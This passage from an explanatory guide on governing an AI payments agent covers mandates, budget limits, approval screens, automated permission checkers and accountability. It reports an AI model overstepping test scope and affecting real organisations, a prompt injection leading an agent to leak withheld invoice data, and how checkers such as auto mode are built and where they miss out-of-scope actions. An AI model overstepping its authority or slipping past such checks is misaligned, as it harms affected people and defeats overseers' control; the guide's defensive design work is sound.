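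Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 test runs, the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute had asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the test ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the proportion does not apply to office work. In its assessment of similar incidents, Anthropic found that the models never pursued any aim other than solving the assigned exercise, and that in some cases they tried to stop the task. It considers such overreach unlikely in ordinary use. However, these models overstepped while pursuing the assigned goal, so a well-chosen goal does not by itself keep an agent within its limits.

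The payments firm still needs written guidance, because no rule can specify how to answer an annoyed supplier or when an invoice looks odd. The firm can leave these judgments to the model if software enforces the limits on money, recipients and tools.

### What developers tell their models about scope

How a model interprets guidance depends partly on its developer. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, including in response to wishes the user has not stated.

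Under the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should consider the intention behind a request as well as its wording. For high-stakes or long-running work, the Spec requires an agreed *scope of autonomy*, which sets out which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending money or disclosing information), and when the agent must pause for clarification or approval. The scope should also include a time limit, after which the work stops unless somebody renews it. The agent must keep to the scope until the user agrees to change it.

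Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, says the company's models should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A programmer who asks for a bug fix, for instance, probably does not want the program rewritten in another language. The models should stay within what people have asked and authorised them to do, and avoid high-stakes actions that the people directing them have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. On long tasks they should look for ways to keep working while a question is open, but pause before anything destructive. If a model cannot finish a task within the rules, the constitution says it is better to report this than to get around a safeguard.

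The words "would prohibit if asked" require the model to guess. That guess may be hard, since Pochampally's three students often disagreed about whether an agent should take an action the user had not requested. The Model Spec reduces the guesswork by having people agree on the scope first, so it is the more useful template for a firm writing a mandate.

Neither document enforces anything in the firm's own systems. The Mythos 5 tests took place after Anthropic had published its constitution, and the model still overstepped. A firm can reasonably prefer a model whose developer trains it to respect scope, but it should set its limits on the assumption that the model might overstep.

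### How a limit gets lost

As the previous section described, a right to send one summary to Alice can become a right to send any mail to anybody. The payments firm could easily make the same mistake with money. The example token for invoice 4711 had the scope "payment:create", which specifies neither an amount nor a supplier. If the payment system checked only the token, the agent could pay €90,000 to a stranger. The limits on amount and supplier have to be in the token, the payment system, or a gateway between the agent and that system.

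Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a formula:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy that the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E gives everything those credentials and checks would let the agent do, and α translates these actions into the terms of the policy. The result must lie within ⟦P⟧, the actions that the policy allows. This condition covers everything the agent *could* do, so a month without violations does not establish that it holds, because the agent may have been able to pay a stranger but never tried.

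The firm can test this without the model by using the agent's credentials to request an unapproved payment of €10,001, a payment to an unknown supplier, and a payment against a settled invoice. These tests should run on a copy of the payment system in case a payment goes through.

The software also needs information about what each tool does. Yan built a system in which users set rules for plain categories of action, such as deleting something or spending money, and a language model sorts the tools into those categories. In Yan's test on 100 tools the model had not seen before, it matched human reviewers on the main action for 90% of the tools and on the full list of actions for 69%. Many of the tools were chosen to be difficult, so these figures may understate the model's everyday accuracy. But if the model labels a deleting tool as a reading tool with high confidence, the user's rule against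 deletion will not apply to it. A payments agent needs only a few tools, so a person can label each one by hand.

Labels can also go out of date. A currency conversion tool might start sending invoices to an outside company without any change to its name or inputs. Zhou and Zhang propose that each tool come with an *effect contract*, which lists the data the tool may read or send, who may receive it, and the changes the tool may make. If the contract changes, someone can check whether the mandate still covers the tool.

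Summaries can also omit limits. A manager approves a €12,000 payment to the printer for invoice 4820, and the agent notes that "the manager approved paying the printer". When the next large invoice arrives, the note seems to cover it. The payment system should keep the original approval, with its invoice number and amount, and ignore the agent's note.

### Limits that several agents share

A limit can be translated correctly and still fail when more than one agent uses it. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent passes the job to two purchasing agents and allows each to make one purchase. Both keep to their limit, and the user ends up with two items.

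With a monthly budget, the same thing happens when two agents check the balance at the same moment. Suppose the payments agent uses one sub-agent for domestic suppliers and another for foreign ones. The firm has spent €388,000 of its €400,000, and each sub-agent has a €9,000 invoice to pay. Both see €12,000 left and pay, which takes the total to €406,000.

To prevent this, the payment system can *reserve* money before it pays. If L is the monthly limit, S the amount spent and R the amount reserved, an agent may reserve a payment a only if:

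a ≤ L − S − R

The domestic agent's request arrives first. The system finds €12,000 available and reserves €9,000. When the foreign agent's request arrives, the system finds only €3,000 available (400,000 − 388,000 − 9,000) and refuses it. The system has to check the balance and make the reservation in one indivisible step, or both requests could still be approved. Once the bank confirms the payment, the €9,000 moves from R to S.

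If the connection drops after the agent submits a payment but before the bank replies, nobody at the firm knows whether the money has gone, and trying again might pay the supplier twice. Payment software usually prevents double payment by giving every attempt at the same payment the same identifier, so that the bank can recognise a repeat and ignore it. Zhou and Zhang point out that after a timeout an agent might instead split the payment in two or switch to another tool, and the new requests would no longer carry the old identifier.

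The firm can tie the identifier to the invoice, so the payment system never pays more than the outstanding amount, whichever tool the agent uses. The €9,000 should stay reserved until the bank reports what happened. That may hold up another supplier's payment for a few hours, but releasing the money too early could take the firm over its budget.

### Authorising purchases in advance

Online shops and card companies need to know whether an agent has its user's authority to make a purchase. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group. AP2 provides two ways to prove that authority.

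Both rely on signed digital records called mandates. Version 0.2 of the protocol, described in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, has a *Checkout Mandate* for what the agent buys and a *Payment Mandate* for how it pays. Each is *closed* if it covers one exact transaction, or *open* if it contains conditions that a later transaction must meet. Older articles, such as PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, use the original names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".

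If the user is present, the agent assembles a basket, and the user sees the final items and price before signing closed mandates. If the user will be away, the process is longer:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants.
2. The user reviews the conditions on a screen controlled by ordinary software, without a language model, and signs open mandates. These include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
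3. The agent finds a suitable offer and signs closed mandates for it with its own key.
4. The shop and the payment companies check the purchase against the user's conditions, and reject it if it breaks one. A shop that is unsure can bring the user back to confirm.

In the documentation's sample purchase, the user authorises one pair of gold sneakers from one shop, for up to $200, within an hour. The agent finds them for $199 and buys them. If the user had approved the exact basket, any dispute would be about that basket. But because the user gave authority in advance, they have authorised any purchase that meets the conditions, even one they would have rejected on sight. The conditions therefore have to cover whatever the user would have checked in person.

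AP2 assumes that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, and treats every agent as a potential attacker. Its *Payment Mandate* page lists conditions such as allowed payees, a price range, a date range and a total budget. A new payment plus all earlier ones must not exceed the total budget. A manipulated agent may still choose badly, but these conditions cap the loss.

Somebody has to keep that total. According to its documentation, Farigate, a gateway that checks agents' payments, records AP2 budgets as evidence but does not yet enforce them. A customer could sign a budget of €400,000 and see it in every record, but the gateway would not stop the agent from exceeding it.

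A spending limit can also fail if systems read its units differently. AP2 defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. If the firm enters 1,000,000 cents to mean €10,000, a system that reads the number as euros will allow payments of up to €1 million.

As of July 2026, Lumar, which tracks how ready websites are for agents, had found no verified use of the protocol by outside companies in live systems. The current version is built mainly for card payments, and support for bank transfers is planned. A firm that pays invoices by bank transfer can copy the idea of signed conditions, but it will have to enforce them in its own payment system.

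Setting rules in advance does not necessarily protect people better than asking them each time. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another relied on an automated reviewer. The rest set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

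The group with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group asked to approve each action, and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. It saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting rules. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent acted. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when prompted, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

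The agent in this study followed a script, and nobody can approve 600 real actions a day as carefully as 18 simulated ones. The result is still evidence against a mandate that consists mostly of "ask". The payments firm should decide as much as it can beforehand and keep "ask" for cases where the manager will know something the rule could not include.

### The payments agent's mandate

The firm can now write the guided agent's mandate, along with what enforces each part.

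| Part | Terms | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pay valid invoices by their due dates. Use money left over to pay early when the discount earns more than 8% a year | Written guidance, with software calculating the discount |
| Allowed actions | Read the 1,160 undisputed supplier files, match invoices to orders, query a bill with the supplier that sent it, and pay known suppliers into the account on file | The agent's role, the mail system and the payment system |
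| Excluded actions | Change bank details, pay without a matching invoice, or tell one supplier another's terms | No editing tool, a check in the payment system, and a check on outgoing messages |
| Money | Up to €10,000 per invoice without approval, and €400,000 a month in total, including reserved and approved payments | The payment system |
| Expiry | Three months after the start date | The agent's credentials expire on the same day |
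| Stop and ask | The invoice is above €10,000, the supplier is new or has two bank accounts on file, the amount does not match the order, the bank has not confirmed an earlier payment, or the task needs access outside the mandate | The payment system where it can detect the problem, and written guidance for the rest |

The goal puts paying on time ahead of taking discounts because the two can conflict. Suppose €12,000 of the month's budget is left, €9,000 of bills fall due this week, and another supplier offers a good discount for early payment of an €8,000 invoice due next month. If the agent takes the discount, it will have too little left for the bills. An agent told to do both, but not which comes first, might choose either.

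The €10,000 threshold applies to each invoice, so the agent can't avoid approval by paying a €12,000 bill in two halves. But it doesn't stop the agent from paying 40 invoices of €10,000 in one night and using up the month's budget before anyone arrives at work. A daily limit of, say, €40,000 would cut that worst-case loss by 90%, although the manager would have to raise the limit on unusually busy days.

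The mandate also has to cover what the agent does while it waits. The agent should set the doubtful invoice aside and carry on with the others, and it must never treat silence as approval. If nobody has replied by the due date, the agent sends a reminder and the payment goes out late, even if the firm then owes the supplier an apology or interest.

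## Arranging human approval and monitoring

The payments agent's mandate lists the cases in which it has to stop and ask for approval. A person has to answer those requests, and someone also has to notice mistakes among the hundreds of actions the agent takes without asking. A firm can arrange this in five ways and will usually need more than one.

| Form of oversight | What happens | Where it fits | Main weakness |
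|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The agent waits for a yes before every step | An instructed agent with few steps, or a new agent on trial | People stop reading when requests pile up |
| Approve a plan | The agent lists what it intends to do, and a person accepts, edits or rejects the list | A guided agent whose work comes in batches | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Approve at checkpoints | The agent works alone until it reaches an action that the firm has marked in advance | A guided agent with a few risky actions among many harmless ones | The firm may not have foreseen the risky action |
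| Automated checker | A separate model or ordinary software allows or blocks each action | A guided agent that acts too often for people to follow | The checker cannot apply a rule that nobody wrote down |
| Review afterwards | A person checks a sample of finished work | Actions the firm can undo | The review comes too late for anything else |

An instructed agent rarely needs a second approval (see the second section) unless it finds something the clerk may not know, such as an invoice for €3,250 instead of €3,200. A single confirmation screen also gives the clerk a chance to catch a typing error.

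Nobody chooses the guided agent's individual payments, so a person may first consider a payment when asked to approve it. But the agent takes too many actions for a person to approve them all, so the firm has to combine the other four forms.

### How long review takes

Reviewing the guided agent's 600 daily actions would take five hours even at 30 seconds each, half the time assumed in the second section. Thirty seconds is realistic. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers decide whether to approve actions that an agent proposed in email, document and purchasing tasks. The median decision took 16 seconds when people saw only a short description, and 39 seconds when they also saw the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. At 16 seconds each, the firm could review 600 actions in under three hours,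 but the volunteers who saw only the short description approved 55% of the unsafe requests.

If the agent submits a dozen plans a day and the manager spends five minutes on each, review takes one hour. A plan might propose to pay four invoices, query a fifth and leave two until next week. Each plan would cover 50 actions on average, including many routine steps, such as opening a file, that the manager has no reason to see. Plans also put related decisions side by side. Two invoices from one supplier for the same amount are easy to spot on one page, but a manager who approves payments one at a time may not remember the first invoice when the second arrives an hour later.

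Approving a plan protects the firm only if software stops the agent from departing from it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan. The payment system should therefore store the approved invoice numbers and amounts, and reject any other payment until the manager approves a revised plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that the coding agent Devin asks for approval twice, first of its plan and then of the finished code.

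On a long job, the agent may also need to check in partway through. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) observed that people dealing with agents' errors repeatedly confirm the result, find the error, correct it, and have the agent redo everything after it. They then built a model that places checks to minimise the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

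The time saved depends on how often the agent makes errors. If each step has an independent chance p of an error, the chance of at least one error in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1%, that is about 10% after 10 steps and 39% after 50. Zhou and colleagues worked with agents that failed most long tasks, and today's more reliable agents could take more steps between checks. They also assume that the agent can redo its work. The firm cannot undo a payment that has reached a fraudster, so risky payments need approval beforehand, however reliable the agent is.

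### What people and automated checkers catch

Much of the evidence on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users reject only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent presents. The gap suggests that people engage more with plans, but it does not establish that they catch more dangerous actions when reviewing them. Most single commands are probably harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a user may reject a safe plan because they want a different design.

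Anthropic measured this more directly for single commands, in the test mentioned in the second section. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated checker, called *auto mode*, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, while the checker's rate stayed flat.

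Anthropic ran the comparison and sells the product, which is a reason for some caution. The testers also worked in a test environment, with no code of their own to lose, and the study covered only coding. A finance manager who would have to explain a missing €12,000 may read requests more carefully. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss because the people compared were working under the same artificial conditions. A manager with a long queue of requests could tire in the same way.

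Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the checker handles an action:

1. Ordinary software lets through actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's project, which the user can review and reverse.
2. A language model makes a quick yes-or-no decision on everything else, with instructions to lean towards blocking.
3. If the quick decision is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.
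4. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person.

The checking model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not read the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve an action, or the files and web pages the agent has opened, which might contain a prompt injection. In Anthropic's own tests, this process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The checker has since become the default on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

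An independent test in spring 2026 gave a far worse result. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

The 89% and the 81% measure different abilities. Anthropic's planted commands were obviously dangerous. In the ambiguous requests, the command could look ordinary and be wrong only because of its target. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files, and the agent might include a colleague's. The 81% also counts changes that the checking model never saw because the agent made them by editing project files. The model missed 70% of the actions it did examine. Auto mode is therefore good at recognising obvious dangers but poor at inferring limits that nobody stated.

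A November follow-up, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. It tested three products on the same 128 tasks. The permission checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that was in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read.

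Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its scope, for instance that the agent could delete only files belonging to one named person and project. The checkers wrongly approved 8–26% of the same actions, down from 67–92%, and also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Switching to a stronger checking model had not reliably helped. When the agents received the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

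Yang and colleagues took their rules from the benchmark's answer key, so the rules were complete, which a firm's own rules may not be. Even so, the payments firm should give any checker the terms of the mandate, such as "pay only invoices that match an order", before it pays for a better model. It should also have the checker block any action that lacks authority, whatever its risk. In one run with stated rules, the Codex checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and medium risk but still approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the harm would be small or reversible.

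People outside software who took part in Yan's simulated day did better than Anthropic's testers. Those who decided on all 18 actions individually blocked 59.6% of the seven that went beyond the user's request. The prompts described each action in plain language, with the recipient or amount, and more than a third of the actions warranted questioning. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones, which is closer to what a reviewer faces at work. Yan's participants also paid attention to consequences. In the same group, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

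In another of Yan's groups, an automated checker referred doubtful actions to the participants. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but the participants approved them 46% of the time. A firm whose checker refers doubtful actions to a manager can likewise lose much of the checker's benefit if the manager approves unrequested ones.

| Test | What there was to catch | Caught by people | Caught by the checker |
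|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers | One clearly dangerous command per session | 13.6% | 89% |
| Anthropic, internal cases | 52 real actions that overstepped | Not tested | 83% |
| Ji and colleagues | Ordinary-looking actions outside an unstated limit | Not tested | 19% |
| Yang and colleagues, limit stated | The same kind of action | Not tested | 74% to 92% |
| Yan, approval of each action | Seven unrequested actions in a simulated day | 59.6% | No checker |

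### Why people approve too much

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Reviewing an agent's requests encourages this bias because the agent has already made a choice and is usually right. Mitchell and colleagues also describe anchoring: people who see the system's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it. A manager who opens a request headed "Pay the printer €12,000: invoice matches order" starts from the agent's conclusion. The manager could first check the order and work out what the firm owes, but few people will do that 50 times a day.

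*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent. Even 100 approvals in a row may therefore be poor evidence that the agent deserves more freedom.

Many requests are also hard to judge. Someone asked to approve "python3 setup.py", for example, cannot tell what the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. In 80, users had switched to approving everything automatically, some to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

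Reviewers may not notice that their checking has become superficial. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a hidden defect that passed the available checks. People readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem or misread the evidence when they found it. A forged invoice that matches an order is the same kind of defect, because it passes the manager's routine checks.

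Some experienced users may be replacing approval of each action with monitoring. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of Claude Code published in February, found that newer users used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users watch the work and step in when something needs redirecting.

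Users may interrupt an agent for reasons other than safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing context or a correction, and 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more steering. The study does not measure how many harmful actions these users stopped or missed.

Watching an agent and interrupting it also works better for code than for payments, because a programmer can usually test and reverse a change. The payments firm can make interruption useful by holding the day's payments in a queue until four o'clock, so that staff can review the queue and remove doubtful payments before any money moves. The delay does little harm if the agent schedules payments a day before they are due.

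### Giving the reviewer enough to judge

A request can look harmless when the problem lies in an earlier step. In the main example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the totals. A prompt injection in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the individual invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the agent is allowed to send files, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains the rows they wanted to withhold.

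Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval screen. Each had 20 reviewers, who made 240 decisions between them, half on unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
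| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers the facts at all. The difference between the last two screens is small and could be due to chance. The reviewers were unpaid volunteers, and half the requests they saw were unsafe, so they had more reason to be suspicious than a finance manager would. Better screens also led them to reject slightly more legitimate requests, which would delay payments to some suppliers at the payments firm.

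When the agent asks to pay the printer €12,000 for invoice 4820, the manager should see the amount, the account, the matching order, the supplier's last few bills and the rule that triggered the request. The screen should take these facts from the firm's records rather than the agent's summary, which may be wrong. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and suggests that reviewers of high-risk actions write down their reason before they approve or reject them. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes showing whether an action is recoverable. Here, the screen might show that the firm can cancel the payment until four o'clock and after that would depend on the printer for a refund.

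### Checkpoints for the supplier payments

The tiers in the second section already separate payments the agent may make alone from those that need approval. IMDA recommends checkpoints for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and the payments firm needs all three.

| Reason to stop | Example | What the manager should compare |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | A payment above €10,000 | The invoice, the order and the money left this month |
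| Hard to reverse | A first payment to a new supplier | The account number and the record of the call that confirmed it |
| Unusual | A bill more than twice the supplier's normal amount | The supplier's previous bills and the reason for the increase |

The checkpoint for unusual actions can catch payments that the €10,000 threshold misses. If a supplier that normally bills about €2,000 sends an invoice for €9,000, the threshold would not stop the payment, but ordinary software can compare the invoice with the supplier's usual amount and stop it. The software can also stop the agent when it opens files unrelated to its current task or repeatedly tries to use a tool after being denied access.

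The firm can choose how many unusual actions to flag; flagging the most unusual 1% of 600 daily actions would give the manager six requests a day. The monthly budget of €400,000 allows fewer than 40 payments above €10,000, or about two per working day, and new suppliers might add another two requests. At five minutes each, these ten requests would take 50 minutes a day. If the number rises, the firm should find out why before the manager starts to skim them.

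A tired manager will be tempted to approve a supplier permanently. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have similarly either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command that can run almost anything. Tencent's coding assistant, one of IMDA's case studies, limits some of these standing approvals. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, and the assistant can ask again when a new command resembles an approved one but does something riskier. The payments firm could let the manager approve the printer's regular monthly bill for three months in advance, up to a fixed amount.

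The mandate already bars the agent from treating silence as approval. IMDA likewise recommends refusing an action by default if reviewers are unreachable or no approval policy covers the action. A deputy should therefore receive approval requests when the manager is away, because the refusals will otherwise cause late payments.

Actions that no person approves in advance depend on the payment system's limits, an automated check and a later audit. A model is most useful for the automated check when ordinary software cannot apply the rule, for example to stop an email that reveals one supplier's prices to another. The audit should cover only actions that the firm can still correct. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues, human review is not an effective control if the reviewer sees the wrong evidence or reviews the action after the change that matters has happened.

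### Testing whether the oversight works

Very short response times can be a sign of rubber-stamping, as the second section noted. IMDA also suggests tracking the *override rate*, which is how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. If one manager rejects 8% of requests and another rejects none from the same queue, someone should compare their decisions.

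None of these measures shows how many mistakes people miss. A low override rate may only mean the agent is usually right, and a slow response may mean the manager was busy with something else. Reviewers' own impressions are also unreliable. Participants in all three of Yan's groups felt they had a high degree of control, although each group let through at least 40% of the unrequested actions.

The firm can measure the catch rate by adding fake requests to the manager's normal queue that contain mistakes, such as a duplicate invoice or an account number with two digits swapped, and counting how many the manager rejects. The payment system must recognise these requests and refuse to pay them even if the manager approves them. Anthropic took a similar precaution in its test by changing only the text that people saw, so approving the dangerous command did not run it.

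Suppose the firm plants 20 mistakes over two months and the manager catches 15. The measured catch rate is 75%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 53% to 89%. If the manager had caught all 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. A small firm cannot use this test to distinguish a good reviewer from a very good one, but it can discover that a reviewer is catching almost nothing.

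The catch rate also helps the firm estimate how many real errors get through. If the manager catches 75% of errors and stopped three real ones in the same period, there were probably about four in total (3 ÷ 0.75), so about one got through. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the firm plants only obviously wrong invoices, it will overestimate the catch rate and underestimate how many real errors get through.

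The planted cases should therefore include some that look ordinary, and some should arrive late in the day, after the manager has handled a long queue. Staff should know that the firm runs such tests, but not when. It is also worth giving the same cases to the automated checker to find out whether it and the manager miss different ones. If they miss the same cases, having both adds little protection.

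If a reviewer does poorly on the test, the firm should usually change the work before blaming the reviewer. It can send fewer requests, show better evidence or move the task to someone who knows the suppliers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention and training them to recognise their own fatigue. The firm should then repeat the test, because a new screen may look clearer without helping reviewers catch more errors.

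### The case for keeping human approval

In Anthropic's test, an automated checker caught 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands and people caught 13.6%, so keeping human reviewers may seem pointless. People stopped only six of the 116 commands the checker missed. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89% to just under 90%.

The case for keeping human approvers is stronger when the command doesn't show the danger. A checker can apply only the rules and facts it receives, and Yang and colleagues found that the problem was usually a missing rule. The finance manager may know that the firm is in dispute with a builder, or that the director has promised to pay a struggling supplier first, even though neither fact is in any system. When a request involves either fact, the manager can make the right decision and then add the missing rule to the mandate. Nobody has yet tested how often managers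 do this, so the argument still rests on how the systems work.

Even a low catch rate can justify a review when the possible loss is large. If p is the chance that a request is wrong, c the chance that the reviewer notices, L the money the firm would lose and w the cost of the reviewer's time, a review pays for itself when:

p × c × L > w

If one in 200 requests for a first payment to a new supplier is fraudulent and the money can't be recovered, reviewing a €12,000 request with a catch rate of only 13.6% saves an average of 0.005 × 0.136 × €12,000, or €8.16. The review is worthwhile because it takes five minutes of the manager's time, which costs €3 at €36 an hour. Reviewing a €300 bill on the same assumptions saves only about 20 cents, so it isn't worthwhile. If better evidence raised the catch rate to 76%, the rate for the best screen Hossain and colleagues tested, the smallest payment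 worth reviewing would fall from about €4,400 to about €800. The firm has reason to review even smaller first payments to new suppliers, because the first approval also protects later payments to the same account.

The formula treats each review separately, but every extra request takes reviewers' attention from the others and lowers c for all of them. Requiring approval for everything would therefore weaken the reviews that matter most. Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's paid testers caught few dangerous commands, but in Yan's simulated day of only 18 actions, people who reviewed every action blocked slightly more of the overreach (59.6%) than those who had an automated checker (53.9%). Some laws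 require human oversight regardless of the catch rate, as a later section explains.

Regular review also keeps people able to take over from the agent. Mitchell and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. If the payments agent breaks down on the last day of the month, someone at the firm has to know which suppliers to pay first and what a normal bill from each looks like. Reviewing ten well-chosen requests a day will help the manager stay familiar with both, and staff could occasionally handle a morning's payments without the agent.

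## Naming an owner, keeping records and stopping an agent

If the payments agent pays a supplier twice, someone at the firm has to get the money back, find out what went wrong and decide whether the agent may keep working. Different people will probably do these jobs, and the firm should choose them before the agent makes its first payment. Microsoft recommends giving every agent a named owner, who handles approvals and incidents, and a written statement of what the agent may do and why.

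### Dividing responsibility inside the firm

IMDA divides the work among four groups. Leaders set the goals, the permitted uses and the limits on data. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent, and teach people how to use it. Security staff set the minimum safeguards and attack the system to find its weaknesses. Users attend training, follow the rules and report problems promptly.

The accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's case studies, made a similar division for an application in which three agents draft sections of internal reports. The payments firm could adapt it like this:

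| At PwC Singapore | What they answer for | At the payments firm |
|---|---|---|
| Use case owner | Whether the business needs the application, and whether people oversee it properly | The finance manager |
| Technology risk team | Advice on risks, access rights and controls | The head of IT security |
| AI Factory, the team that built it | Design, guardrails, monitoring and updates when the model changes | The IT department |
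| Users and subject specialists | Checking and approving each draft before anyone relies on it | The clerk, for the instructed agent. Nobody, for the guided agent |

PwC's arrangement relies on a specialist reading every draft, but nobody reads every payment the guided agent makes. The finance manager therefore has to answer for what replaces that check, including the approval threshold, the audit sample size and who does the auditing. PwC doesn't report how well its division of responsibility has worked when something went wrong.

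Some firms leave responsibility for AI agents entirely to security staff because nobody else has claimed it. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, calls this a mistake in an interview for *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026). Nandakumara thinks the business leader who approved the use should own the outcome, while the head of security should own the guardrails, including what the agent can access and how quickly the firm can stop it. This division makes sense for payments. Security staff can confirm that the agent had the right to pay €9,000, but they can't tell whether the firm ever ordered the goods. They can also enforce a €10,000 threshold, but the finance manager should set it.

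### From the clerk's instruction to the manager's mandate

When the instructed agent pays invoice 4711, the firm can easily find the person who decided to pay it. If the clerk typed the wrong invoice number, the mistake is the clerk's. If the instruction was correct but the agent paid into an old account, the mistake lies with whoever maintains the supplier file or built the agent.

With the guided agent, the decision that mattered may have been made months before the agent acts. Suppose the finance manager wrote the mandate on 1 October, when borrowing cost the firm 8% a year. In November the bank raises the rate to 12%, and nobody updates the mandate. On 3 December the agent pays a €10,000 invoice 20 days early for a 0.5% discount. The discount earns about 9.2% a year, so it passes the mandate's test. But the firm saves only €50 and pays about €65 to borrow the money for those 20 days.

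The agent followed its mandate, the payment system worked correctly, and nobody at the firm made a decision about that invoice. The mistake was leaving the 8% figure unchanged in November, so an investigator who looks only at the events of 3 December will not find it.

The manager who wrote the mandate may later change jobs. The firm should therefore assign ownership to the post of finance manager, and have each new holder read and sign the mandate before taking it over. If the new manager refuses to sign, the agent should stop until someone revises the terms. The firm also needs to keep old versions of the mandate so it can tell which terms applied to an earlier payment.

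An approval adds another person to the chain of responsibility. If the manager's deputy approves a forged €12,000 invoice, the deputy is responsible for that decision, but only to the extent that the approval screen showed the facts needed to judge it. The team that designed the screen is responsible for anything it left out.

### Named-person rules in finance

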